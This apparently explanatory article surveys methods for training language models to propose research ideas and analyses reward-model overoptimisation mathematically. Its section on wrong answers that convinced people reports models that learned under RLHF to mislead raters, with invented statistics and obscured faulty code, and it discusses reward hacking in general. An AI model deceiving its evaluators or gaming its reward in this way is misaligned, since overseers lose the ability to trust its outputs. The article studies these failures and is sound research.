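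Gu and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model for each rater. Ratings on a scale show how strongly a person prefers an idea, which a choice between two outputs doesn't. To use this, the training converts the ratings y of the five ideas for a request into target probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{y_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{y_k/T}}$$

The reward model learns to match both these probabilities and the ratings. When T is 0.5, an idea rated one point higher than another gets 7.4 times its probability, and an idea rated two points higher gets about 55 times.

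The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, then learned from the reward model without any new ratings. It wrote eight ideas for each request. Another language model reworded them in plain, modest language, so that persuasive writing wouldn't help, and the reward model scored the reworded versions. A quality judge, also a language model, graded the original versions from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The full reward was

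$$R=s_{\text{taste}}-\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-q_d}{4}-p_{\text{format}}-p_{\text{length}}$$

where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the reward model's score and $q_d$ is the grade for quality d. An idea with the lowest grade on all five loses 5 points, more than the whole range of the researchers' ratings. These deductions mattered all the more because Gu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero.

One prompt was a request for ideas about building simulated environments in which language models learn to use tools. Before training, the policy's idea was a framework for "dynamic" environments with several agents. After training on Haiku's ratings, its idea was a controlled comparison in which models attempt identical tasks while either a program or a language model tracks the environment's state. The new idea is less ambitious, but it is much clearer what a researcher would do and learn from it.

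For the final test, each researcher compared 30 of their own policy's ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One preferred the policy's idea in 19 pairs and the other in 17. Neither count is distinguishable from chance. If a researcher had tossed a coin each time, the probability of 19 or more wins would be

$$\sum_{k=19}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\frac{1}{2^{30}}\approx 0.10$$

and the probability of 17 or more would be 0.29. A standard two-sided test doubles these to 0.20 and 0.58, and passing the usual 5% threshold would have taken 21 wins. Combining the two researchers gives 36 wins out of 60, which a coin would equal or beat about 8% of the time.

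The test was also too small to show that the method failed. The first researcher's true rate of preferring the policy could plausibly be from 46% to 78%. If it were 60%, reliably detecting that preference would take about 200 comparisons.

A model that matches GPT-4.1 and is small enough to run in a lab would be useful to researchers who want to keep their ideas private. But the team that trained the policy didn't compare it with the same model before training, so their results don't show what the ratings added. The only comparison of that kind used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge a policy trained on Terra's own ratings. Terra chose the trained policy's idea in 60 of 76 pairs.

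### Human and AI raters

Gu and colleagues also tested how well each reward model predicted the other raters' preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs of ideas that each reward model ranked in the same order as the rater did.

| Rater whose preferences it predicts | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
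| PhD 1 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| PhD 2 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 |
| Terra | 67.3 | 59.9 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| Gemini | 71.1 | 60.3 | 83.6 | 91.9 | 91.3 |
| Haiku | 71.7 | 60.0 | 82.7 | 90.7 | 91.7 |

A reward model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other researcher's ratings almost as well as a model trained on the other researcher's own ratings. The same was broadly true among the AI raters. Predictions were much worse between people and AI raters, and the model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted the second researcher's ratings slightly worse than chance.

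AI raters may well have different taste from people, but other differences could also explain the gap. The reward models trained on AI ratings read a literature review along with each idea, while those trained on human ratings read only the request and the idea. The researchers who rated ideas also gave each one a single score for how much they liked it, while the AI raters gave seven scores, for qualities such as feasibility and expected effectiveness, which Gu and colleagues added up. Gu and colleagues would need to train all the reward models on the same inputs and the same kind of rating to tell whether taste explains the gap.

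The two researchers' similar results are also hard to interpret. The researchers seem to work in the same lab, so they may have similar standards. Every set of five ideas also included some from weak models and some from strong ones, so a reward model could do fairly well just by recognising the stronger models' work.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues removed parts of the reward for the policy trained on Terra's ratings and had Terra compare the results with those of the full version. Without the quality deductions, the policy lost 69 of 76 comparisons, although it had concentrated even more on Terra's taste. This is what overoptimisation would produce, because the policy had learned to score well on a reward model that only imitated Terra.

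The taste score seemed to help, since the policy trained without it lost 51 of 76 comparisons, more than chance would easily explain. The policy trained without the rewording lost 45, which could be due to chance. No person judged any of these variants, and nobody carried out any of TIGER's ideas.

### Training on citations

Tong and colleagues used a whole field's citations instead of one person's ratings. They first trained a judge on their 720,341 pairs of papers. For each pair, the judge read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. This reward is verifiable because a program can look up citation counts.

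In testing, the judge compared each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The larger judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 81.6% without this training. With 1,000 test pairs, the 1.1-point gap between the two models could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science and worse in mathematics and physics.

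Tong and colleagues checked for some obvious shortcuts. Training still improved the judges by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, or when they were on similar topics. The larger judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. Those papers had little time to collect citations, so the test shows that the judge can predict early popularity, but it doesn't show whether the judge can recognise a paper that the field will take ten years to appreciate.

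The second stage trained an idea generator. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper, it proposed several follow-up ideas, each written as a title and abstract. The 4-billion-parameter version of the judge compared every idea with every other one, which takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Tong and colleagues prefer this to scoring ideas one at a time because choosing the better of two ideas is easier than giving one idea a number.

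Tong and colleagues tested the generator on 200 papers it hadn't trained on, with three language models voting on which ideas had more potential impact. The larger generator's ideas beat its base model's 81.5% of the time. When they used an ordinary language model that hadn't been trained on citations as the judge during training, the generator still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations.

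The citation data probably helped, because the advantage over the untrained judge was larger, 83.0% against 70.5%, on starting papers published after the training period. In a separate test against ideas from the three voting models, the trained generator won 54.2% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for its base model.

The judge learned only from papers whose authors had done the work, so when an abstract reported a large improvement, an experiment normally supported it. The generator writes abstracts for studies that nobody has done, so it can describe a promising method that might fail if tested. A judge that has learned which finished papers become popular may not be able to tell which proposals would turn into good papers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on AI judges and didn't carry out any of the ideas, and they suggest trying some as a next step.

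*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained against a learned measure of impact produced ideas that were judged better than those of a model trained only to imitate examples. The judges were again language models, all three from OpenAI.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on which journal or conference accepted each paper instead of on citations. Acceptance decisions arrive sooner than citations, so a model can learn from recent work, but they also contain the noise in peer review. Gong and colleagues studied only the social sciences and left open whether the method would work in the natural sciences or engineering.

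### Plans graded against published papers

Goel and colleagues did the most thorough human evaluation. They trained a model to write research plans for goals that people had already chosen, then recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare its plans with the original model's for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes for each judgement, or 225 hours in total.

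The abstract says that experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals, while the detailed results give 70% as the share of individual judgements. Either way, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The experts also gave separate verdicts on different qualities of the plans:

| Quality | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
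| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more complete but also more complicated. The experts still preferred them overall, much as reviewers in the Stanford study of research ideas gave feasibility little weight in their overall scores. The average rating for usefulness to a graduate student rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale. Nobody carried out the plans, so it isn't known whether the extra steps would have improved the results or wasted the student's time.

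All three experts agreed on only 33 of the 100 goals, preferring the trained model's plan for 31 and the original's for 2. If each expert had independently chosen the trained model's plan 70% of the time, all three would have agreed on about 37 goals, favoring the trained model's plan for 34 and the original's for 3. The experts' shared preference for the trained model's plans therefore accounts for all of their agreement. There is no sign that they also agreed about which goals it had handled especially well or badly, although tied scores could have hidden some agreement.

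The complexity probably came from the grader, a frozen copy of the original model. During training, the grader rated the plans increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rated them less efficient. After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose as fast. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. They had also limited plans to 750 words, because early versions of the training produced much longer ones.

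Goel and colleagues write that their training may be "eliciting" planning ability the model already had, and that teaching new planning skills may require better learning algorithms. One of their results fits this explanation well. A model trained only on medical goals improved its scores on machine learning plans by 15%. On plans for goals from recent preprints in other quantitative subjects, it did better than a model trained on such goals. It can't have learned much physics or computer science from medical papers, so it probably learned general habits such as being specific and addressing every requirement.

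The scores also depend heavily on how a plan is written. Goel and colleagues had a language model summarize the solutions in the original papers, then graded the summaries. These satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items, even though the rubrics came from the same papers, while plans from a trained 4-billion-parameter model satisfied 29.7%. Goel and colleagues found that the summaries were vague and left out important details, so the small model's higher score doesn't mean that it had found better methods.

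### Rubrics that give away the answer

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, found another problem with grading plans this way. They gave a language model the research goals and rubrics from several datasets and asked which rubric items it could infer from the goal alone. The model picked out 31% of the items for Goel and colleagues' machine learning goals. A plan could satisfy some of these by rewording the goal. But Goel and colleagues included some such items on purpose, because a plan should meet the requirements stated in its goal.

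To reduce the overlap, Wang and colleagues wrote each question from a paper's aims and background, and a reference answer from its method and experiments. A language model proposed grading criteria from both, then kept the ones that mattered most to the answer. In the resulting set of 20,000 papers, the questions revealed only 3.7% of the criteria.

They used each rubric twice in training. First, the model was given the rubric and served as a teacher for a copy of itself without the rubric, which learned to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions. They then applied reinforcement learning, using the rubric score as the reward. The training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of methodological innovation from 18.7 to 24.5 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 36.6 without the training. The judge was again a language model, so "innovation" here means coverage of the work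 in a particular paper.

Separating the question from the criteria makes it harder to score points by paraphrasing, but a criterion with no basis in the question may simply be a choice the original researchers happened to make. This may matter little for routine work, such as testing a drug or comparing two algorithms, which can be done sensibly in only a few ways. But a new problem may have many good approaches, and the rubric contains only the published one.

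### Rewards that favour the expected idea

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model summaries of two papers and trained it to predict the main insight of a later published paper that built on both. The reward was a language model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how similar the prediction was to the real insight.

On papers published after those used in training, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's similarity scores were 35% higher than those of Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro. Two PhD students who checked 30 pairs also found the trained model's predictions closer to the real insights than the base model's. Tong and colleagues' citation judge chose the trained model's ideas 68% of the time, although He-Yueya and colleagues hadn't used citations as a reward.

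A model that can predict the next paper from two older ones has learned something about how research develops, and it could help a scientist find a promising combination sooner. But an idea that differed from the published one would get a low score even if it was better. The task is also easier than finding a new idea from scratch, because somebody has already picked two papers that turned out to be worth combining. He-Yueya and colleagues don't train for novelty, but they suggest that future measures should give it more weight.

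Sauter, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EvoIdeator*, did include innovation in their reward, but gave it low priority. A judge checked each proposal against nine items. Five were primary (grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, risks and method), and the other four, including innovation, were secondary. If P is the number of primary items a proposal satisfies and S is the number of secondary ones, the published reward is

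$$r=\begin{cases}P & \text{if } P\ge 4\\ P+S & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Once a proposal satisfies four primary items, innovation adds nothing to its score. The published formula can also lower a proposal's score when the proposal improves. A proposal that satisfies three primary items and all four secondary ones scores 7, while one that satisfies all nine items scores only 5. The training code may differ from the published formula.

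The trained model learned to write well-grounded proposals and to revise them in response to written criticism. Its first drafts satisfied the innovation item 32% of the time, compared with 21% for the base model and 55% for Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model without this training. The test had only 96 questions, so the improvement over the base model could be due to chance. Sauter and colleagues say the lower innovation scores are expected given their priorities. Their evaluation, too, used only AI judges.

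### Trained systems whose ideas somebody tried

At least one system trained on reviews has had its ideas implemented. *LDC* (2024) describes the training method, which fine-tunes a model on research papers and ideas, trains separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, and then uses reinforcement learning against all three. Li and Chen, who reconstructed the history of several research projects, describe a system from the same group that combined such an idea generator with an AI agent that writes and runs code. The reward models were trained on public reviews of 4,271 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS.

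The agent started from existing code for each task and tried to improve it. Performance rose by 44.2% on average, and half of the runs gained more than 10%, so the ideas were at least usable. But an earlier version of the system, whose idea generator had not received this training, gained 39.7% on average, and its ideas received the same innovativeness rating, 3.9. The earlier experiments used GPT-4 and the later ones Claude 3.7, so a better model could explain the small difference in performance.

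Li and Chen report that the experiments succeeded because of feedback from running the code. Without it, a model given a single prompt failed on every task because it couldn't find and fix its errors. Testing what the reviews contributed would require having the same agent carry out ideas that the same generator produced before and after training.

Other developers have rewarded ideas for their measured results instead of their ratings. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model suggests a change to a machine learning program and another model implements it. The first model receives a reward if the program's performance improves and a penalty if the idea is ineffective or invalid. Each idea gets only one attempt at implementation, so the model may be penalized for a good idea that needs several.

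*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) applied the same principle to more open-ended problems. A model proposed ways to improve language model training, and an automated system ran the experiments. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the details of what appears to be the same study. For ideas about post-training, the reward was the resulting model's accuracy. For ideas about pre-training, it was 1 divided by the resulting model's loss, a measure of prediction error. Ideas whose code failed received a reward of 0. Testing a batch of ideas took 256 graphics processors for post-training and 1,024 for pre-training.

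The average reward rose, but the best reward in each round did not. This matters more in research than in most other uses of reinforcement learning, because one excellent idea is worth more than many decent ones. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, and since failed ideas received no reward, simple and safe ideas had an advantage. By the end of training, the model had converged on two ideas.

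## What happens when a model is optimised hard against ratings

As Goel and colleagues trained their planning model, the training grader's scores for its plans kept rising after a stronger model's scores for the same plans had begun to lag. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, RLHF runs usually follow this pattern. The training reward climbs steadily, while the model's results on separate tests improve, peak and then decline. When this happens, the reward model may still predict ratings of ordinary answers very well but be a poor guide to the quality of the answers it scores highest.

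### Why the highest scores mislead

Any score is partly quality and partly error. If a developer samples a thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner is probably good, but it is probably also one that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect for the simplest case. If quality X and error Z are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, then an answer with score s has an expected quality of

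$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When error varies as much as quality does, an answer that scores 3 has a true quality of 1.5 on average. The developer gets only half the improvement the score indicates, but a higher score still means a better answer, so errors like these could never make the answers worse, however hard anyone optimised.

In practice the answers do get worse, so some of the errors must behave differently. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the policy drifting away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Suppose longer answers in the training data were always better. The reward model learns that length is good, and the policy writes longer and longer answers. Eventually they are much longer than anything the raters saw, and extra length stops improving them, but the reward model's score keeps rising.

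### The curves of 2022

To measure the decline, Gao and colleagues needed to score a huge number of answers, and human ratings would have cost too much. They replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score, the "gold reward", as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

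They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The alternative was ordinary reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is how fast the answers improve at first, and b is how quickly that improvement slows and then reverses.

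Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $a-2bd=0$, so the gold reward peaks at $d=a/2b$ with a gain of $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, $a-b\log d-b=0$, so it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ with a gain of $bd$. Best-of-n loses its entire gain when $d$ reaches twice its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so when $d$ reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

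In best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so it depends only on the number of samples. With the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. At n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried, the KL divergence is 10.0 and d is 3.16. The gain would be 1.16, so sampling more than forty times as many answers would produce a slightly worse one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

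One of the prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score, which also comes from a model, was higher for the pothole than for the sponge.

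Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons was not as good as having four times as many. A larger policy started out better but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### What later tests changed

The rise and fall in quality is better supported than the exact formulas. Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences, but a simple quadratic in d fits about as well.

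Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, M comparisons and a KL budget of K allow a gain of at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log M\}}$$

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers. (The full version also includes a term for how far comparisons on one prompt help with another.) Drifting further than log M is then pointless, because the ratings don't contain enough information to guide the policy any further.

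Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The highest gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the precise form is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish very fast. If the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula is right, raising the limit on the gain by 41% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 33,000 to about 1.1 billion. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they left tests with human raters to future work.

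In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some AI judges of creative writing to reason before giving a verdict and others to answer immediately. They treated the verdicts of a gold model, which they had trained on Reddit users' votes for stories, as correct. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size. Yet when the judges supplied the rewards for training a writing model, those that answered immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons.

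In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's Elo rating under the gold model climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the final version would win about 15% of contests against the version at the peak. Training had raised the judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but the writer trained against the untrained judge finished slightly higher, at 542. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive. Even so, 83% accuracy on published papers wouldn't show that a judge of research ideas is safe to train against.

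### New ideas and the reward model's errors

Overoptimisation should be worse when the goal is novelty, because a reward model learns from ideas that people have already rated, and the ideas a developer most wants are unlike those. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the ratings carry no information about an answer that nobody compared, so the best estimate of its quality is the average. Real reward models do generalise from similar answers. They give every answer a score, but the score rests on less evidence when the answer is less like those that people rated.

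As a toy example, suppose 99% of a policy's ideas are familiar and 1% are unfamiliar. Both kinds are equally good on average, and their quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar ideas and 2 on unfamiliar ones. The developer keeps only the ideas that the reward model scores above some threshold.

| Score required | Share of all ideas that pass | Unfamiliar ideas among those kept | Average true quality of those kept |
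|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 26 | 5% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1 in 220 | 20% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,900 | 68% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1 in 7,700 | 97% | 1.2 |

Quality rises and then falls, much as in the curves of 2022. It falls because unfamiliar ideas come to dominate the output. These ideas are no better than familiar ones, but the reward model makes larger mistakes in scoring them, and harder selection favours the ideas it overrates most. Someone looking only at the output would think training was working very well, since the model's ideas become more original and score higher.

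These mistakes are also hard to notice. A developer who reads a few answers to the riddle will realise that something is wrong, because anyone can see that a tornado doesn't hold water. But an overrated research idea looks like what the developer was hoping for, and experts are unreliable judges of untried ideas, so somebody may have to do the research to find out whether the idea is good. When the reward model underrates an idea, the mistake is even harder to notice, because the policy stops producing ideas like it.

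One way the argument could be wrong is that the reward model's errors might not grow as ideas become less familiar, perhaps because good new ideas resemble good old ones in ways it can learn, such as careful reasoning. Tong and colleagues found a little support for this, since their citation judge was as accurate on papers from 2025 as on earlier ones. But those were finished papers written by people, and a policy searching for high scores produces a different mixture of ideas.

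Valuable new ideas might also be closer to the original policy than they sound. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of the policy's outputs have changed, which isn't directly related to how original an idea is. Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny, well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour a lot. A proposal to apply a known statistical method to a known disease for the first time may be new to science even if the reward model was trained on many examples of both the method and the disease. The argument is therefore much stronger for an idea like relativity than for this kind of recombination, which is a large part of ordinary research. It would also fail where people can check new ideas quickly enough to correct the reward model before the policy exploits its errors.

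### Wrong answers that convinced people

The gold-model experiments all treat the rater as correct. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up does not cover a second gap, between what raters choose and what people really want. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied that gap with human raters.

One task was answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and the rater had three minutes to decide which was right, with the passage available. The other task was writing programs to solve algorithmic problems. Raters had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers with relevant experience, and the 10 for the programming task were students who knew Python well. Raters in both tasks got bonuses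 for being right and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model learned from judgements of similar arguments and once with one learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests to judge programs, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters.

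| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. With the first reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

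The raters put slightly more effort into checking programs after the model was trained, spending 558 seconds on average instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the raters had to depend on their tests. On the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The trained model defended one answer consistently and invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics.

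Both models were small by today's standards, at 7 billion parameters. The time limit matters too, since reading 5,000 tokens takes most people more than ten minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't test how the results change with better raters or more time. They also asked only whether each output was correct, and more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit. They did show that a policy can learn to exploit people's weaknesses without any contact with the people who will judge it, because the training reward has similar weaknesses.

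Research gives a policy more room to do this. In the Stanford study, finding out whether a proposal worked took nearly 200 times as long as reviewing it. Wen's programmers could run the program, but a reviewer of a proposal must rely on signs such as a plausible gap in the literature, a sensible list of comparisons and a confident forecast. A policy can learn to supply all of these. Gu and colleagues expected a badly supervised idea generator to produce polished descriptions, repackaged literature and claims to have completed experiments that never happened.

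Expert reviewers may be harder to mislead than Wen's raters were, and a scientist who plans to spend months on an idea will examine it more carefully than someone with a three-minute limit. But few of the ratings in a large training set would come from such people.

### Remedies, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty did little more than stopping early would. The gold reward levelled off sooner, but the answers were no better for any given drift from the original policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

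Length limits address the well-known trick of padding answers to raise ratings. In the work on direct alignment, correcting for length didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Gu and colleagues penalise research ideas longer than 2,000 characters but didn't measure the penalty's separate effect. In their experiments, neutral rewriting had too small an effect to rule out chance, while the AI quality judge had a large one. Rewriting also doesn't change the content, so an impossible study with 500 native speakers is just as attractive in plain language.

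A more general approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower an answer's score when they disagree, since disagreement suggests that the answer is unlike the training data. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If the models' errors are independent, averaging the scores of four models halves the typical error. But models trained on the same ratings will share the raters' mistakes, and they won't disagree about an idea that they all overrate.

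In the toy example, an ideally cautious reward model eliminates overoptimisation, but it also filters out nearly all the unfamiliar ideas, a loss that matters more for research than for chat. Such a model would score each idea at its expected quality, which is 0.8 times the original score for familiar ideas and 0.2 times for unfamiliar ones. If the developer keeps ideas with an expected quality above 2, about 1 in 80 familiar ideas passes, but only about 1 in 260,000 unfamiliar ones, even though the example assumes that the two kinds are equally good.

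To keep the good unfamiliar ideas, the developer has to learn more about them, which is a reason to collect fresh ratings of the policy's latest output and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If a and b stay the same in every round, splitting a drift of d into k rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. At the point where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. This gain is predicted rather than measured, and it can't keep growing for an unlimited number of rounds. Having the same frozen judge compare new outputs isn't enough, since the writer whose rating fell to 501 was trained that way throughout, on fresh pairs of its own stories.

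Fresh ratings correct the reward model where it disagrees with the raters, but not where the raters themselves are wrong. If Wen's raters had been asked again, they would have approved up to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. The nearest equivalent for an open research problem is to reward ideas for how they turn out, although a model can learn to game a measured outcome too.

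## Whether training on ratings can reach ideas a model rarely produces

Training can fail to teach an excellent idea even if raters would recognise it and the reward model would score it correctly, because they can only score what the policy writes. A short calculation shows how much of this difficulty comes from the KL penalty and how much from sampling.

### The best possible policy

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) is a sum over all possible answers y:

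$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\Big]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by a constant Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving this for r and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the best policy is π*.

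Under the formula, training can raise the probability of any answer that the base model could conceivably produce. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every text its generation rules permit, so in principle training can reach any idea.

Take an idea that the base model proposes once in a billion tries, and suppose that all its other answers earn the same reward as one another. For the best policy to propose the idea 10% of the time, its reward must exceed theirs by

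$$\beta\ln\frac{0.1/0.9}{10^{-9}}\approx 18.5\,\beta$$

With β at 0.1, that is 1.85 points, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that raters would prefer the idea to an ordinary one 86% of the time. This is demanding but not absurd for an excellent idea. (If raters mark the idea down instead, the best policy proposes it even less often than the base model does.)

The change also uses up very little KL divergence:

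$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-9}}+0.9\ln 0.9\approx 1.7\ \text{nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The figure is small because it is an average over the policy's answers, and 90% of them have hardly changed in probability. Picking the best of 15 samples moves the output about as far from the base model by this measure, but the chance that those samples include the idea is only 1 in 67 million.

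### A billion attempts

The formula describes where training would end up if the algorithm could use the reward of every possible answer. Real algorithms learn from the answers the policy samples. If an idea has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For the one-in-a-billion idea, that chance is 63% with a billion samples and 95% with three billion.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a particular idea each time it answers a prompt. The DeepSeekMath algorithm samples 64 answers to a prompt at a time. If training repeated the prompt 100 times, the model would produce 6,400 answers, and the chance that any of them contained the idea would be about 1 in 160,000. Generating a billion proposals of 1,000 tokens each for that one prompt would cost $1 million, at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Removing the penalty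 for moving away from the reference model, by setting β to zero, wouldn't help, because the algorithm still couldn't reward an idea that hadn't appeared in the samples.

Producing the idea once may not be enough either. If one update doubles its probability, the policy will need about half a billion more samples to produce it again. A developer can save the answer and train on it repeatedly instead, but a person or system still has to find it the first time.

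This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats each answer separately, but an update to a neural network changes the probabilities of many answers at once. Rewards on other prompts might train a policy to check whether a method from a neighbouring field applies, which could make the idea a thousand times more likely before the policy had produced it. The formula does not give the size of this effect.

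### Ways to shorten the path

Suppose an idea consists of three unusual choices, and the policy makes each one with probability 1 in 1,000. If every correct choice raises the reward, training can learn them one at a time, with roughly 1,000 samples for each. That is 3,000 samples in all, instead of the billion needed to get all three at once. But this works only if raters score a partly correct idea higher than one with none of the right choices, and they may not. Copernicus's model, for example, put the Sun at the centre but kept the planets moving on circles, and it predicted no better than Ptolemy's.

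Search can also reach ideas that the policy rarely produces, without changing the policy. AlphaGo's imitation network gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, but a Go board has only 361 points, so a program can consider every move and score the positions that follow. A research program can likewise generate many possible next steps, keep the most promising and continue from those. This depends on a reward model that can score unfinished ideas, and a longer search is more likely to find ideas that the reward model overrates.

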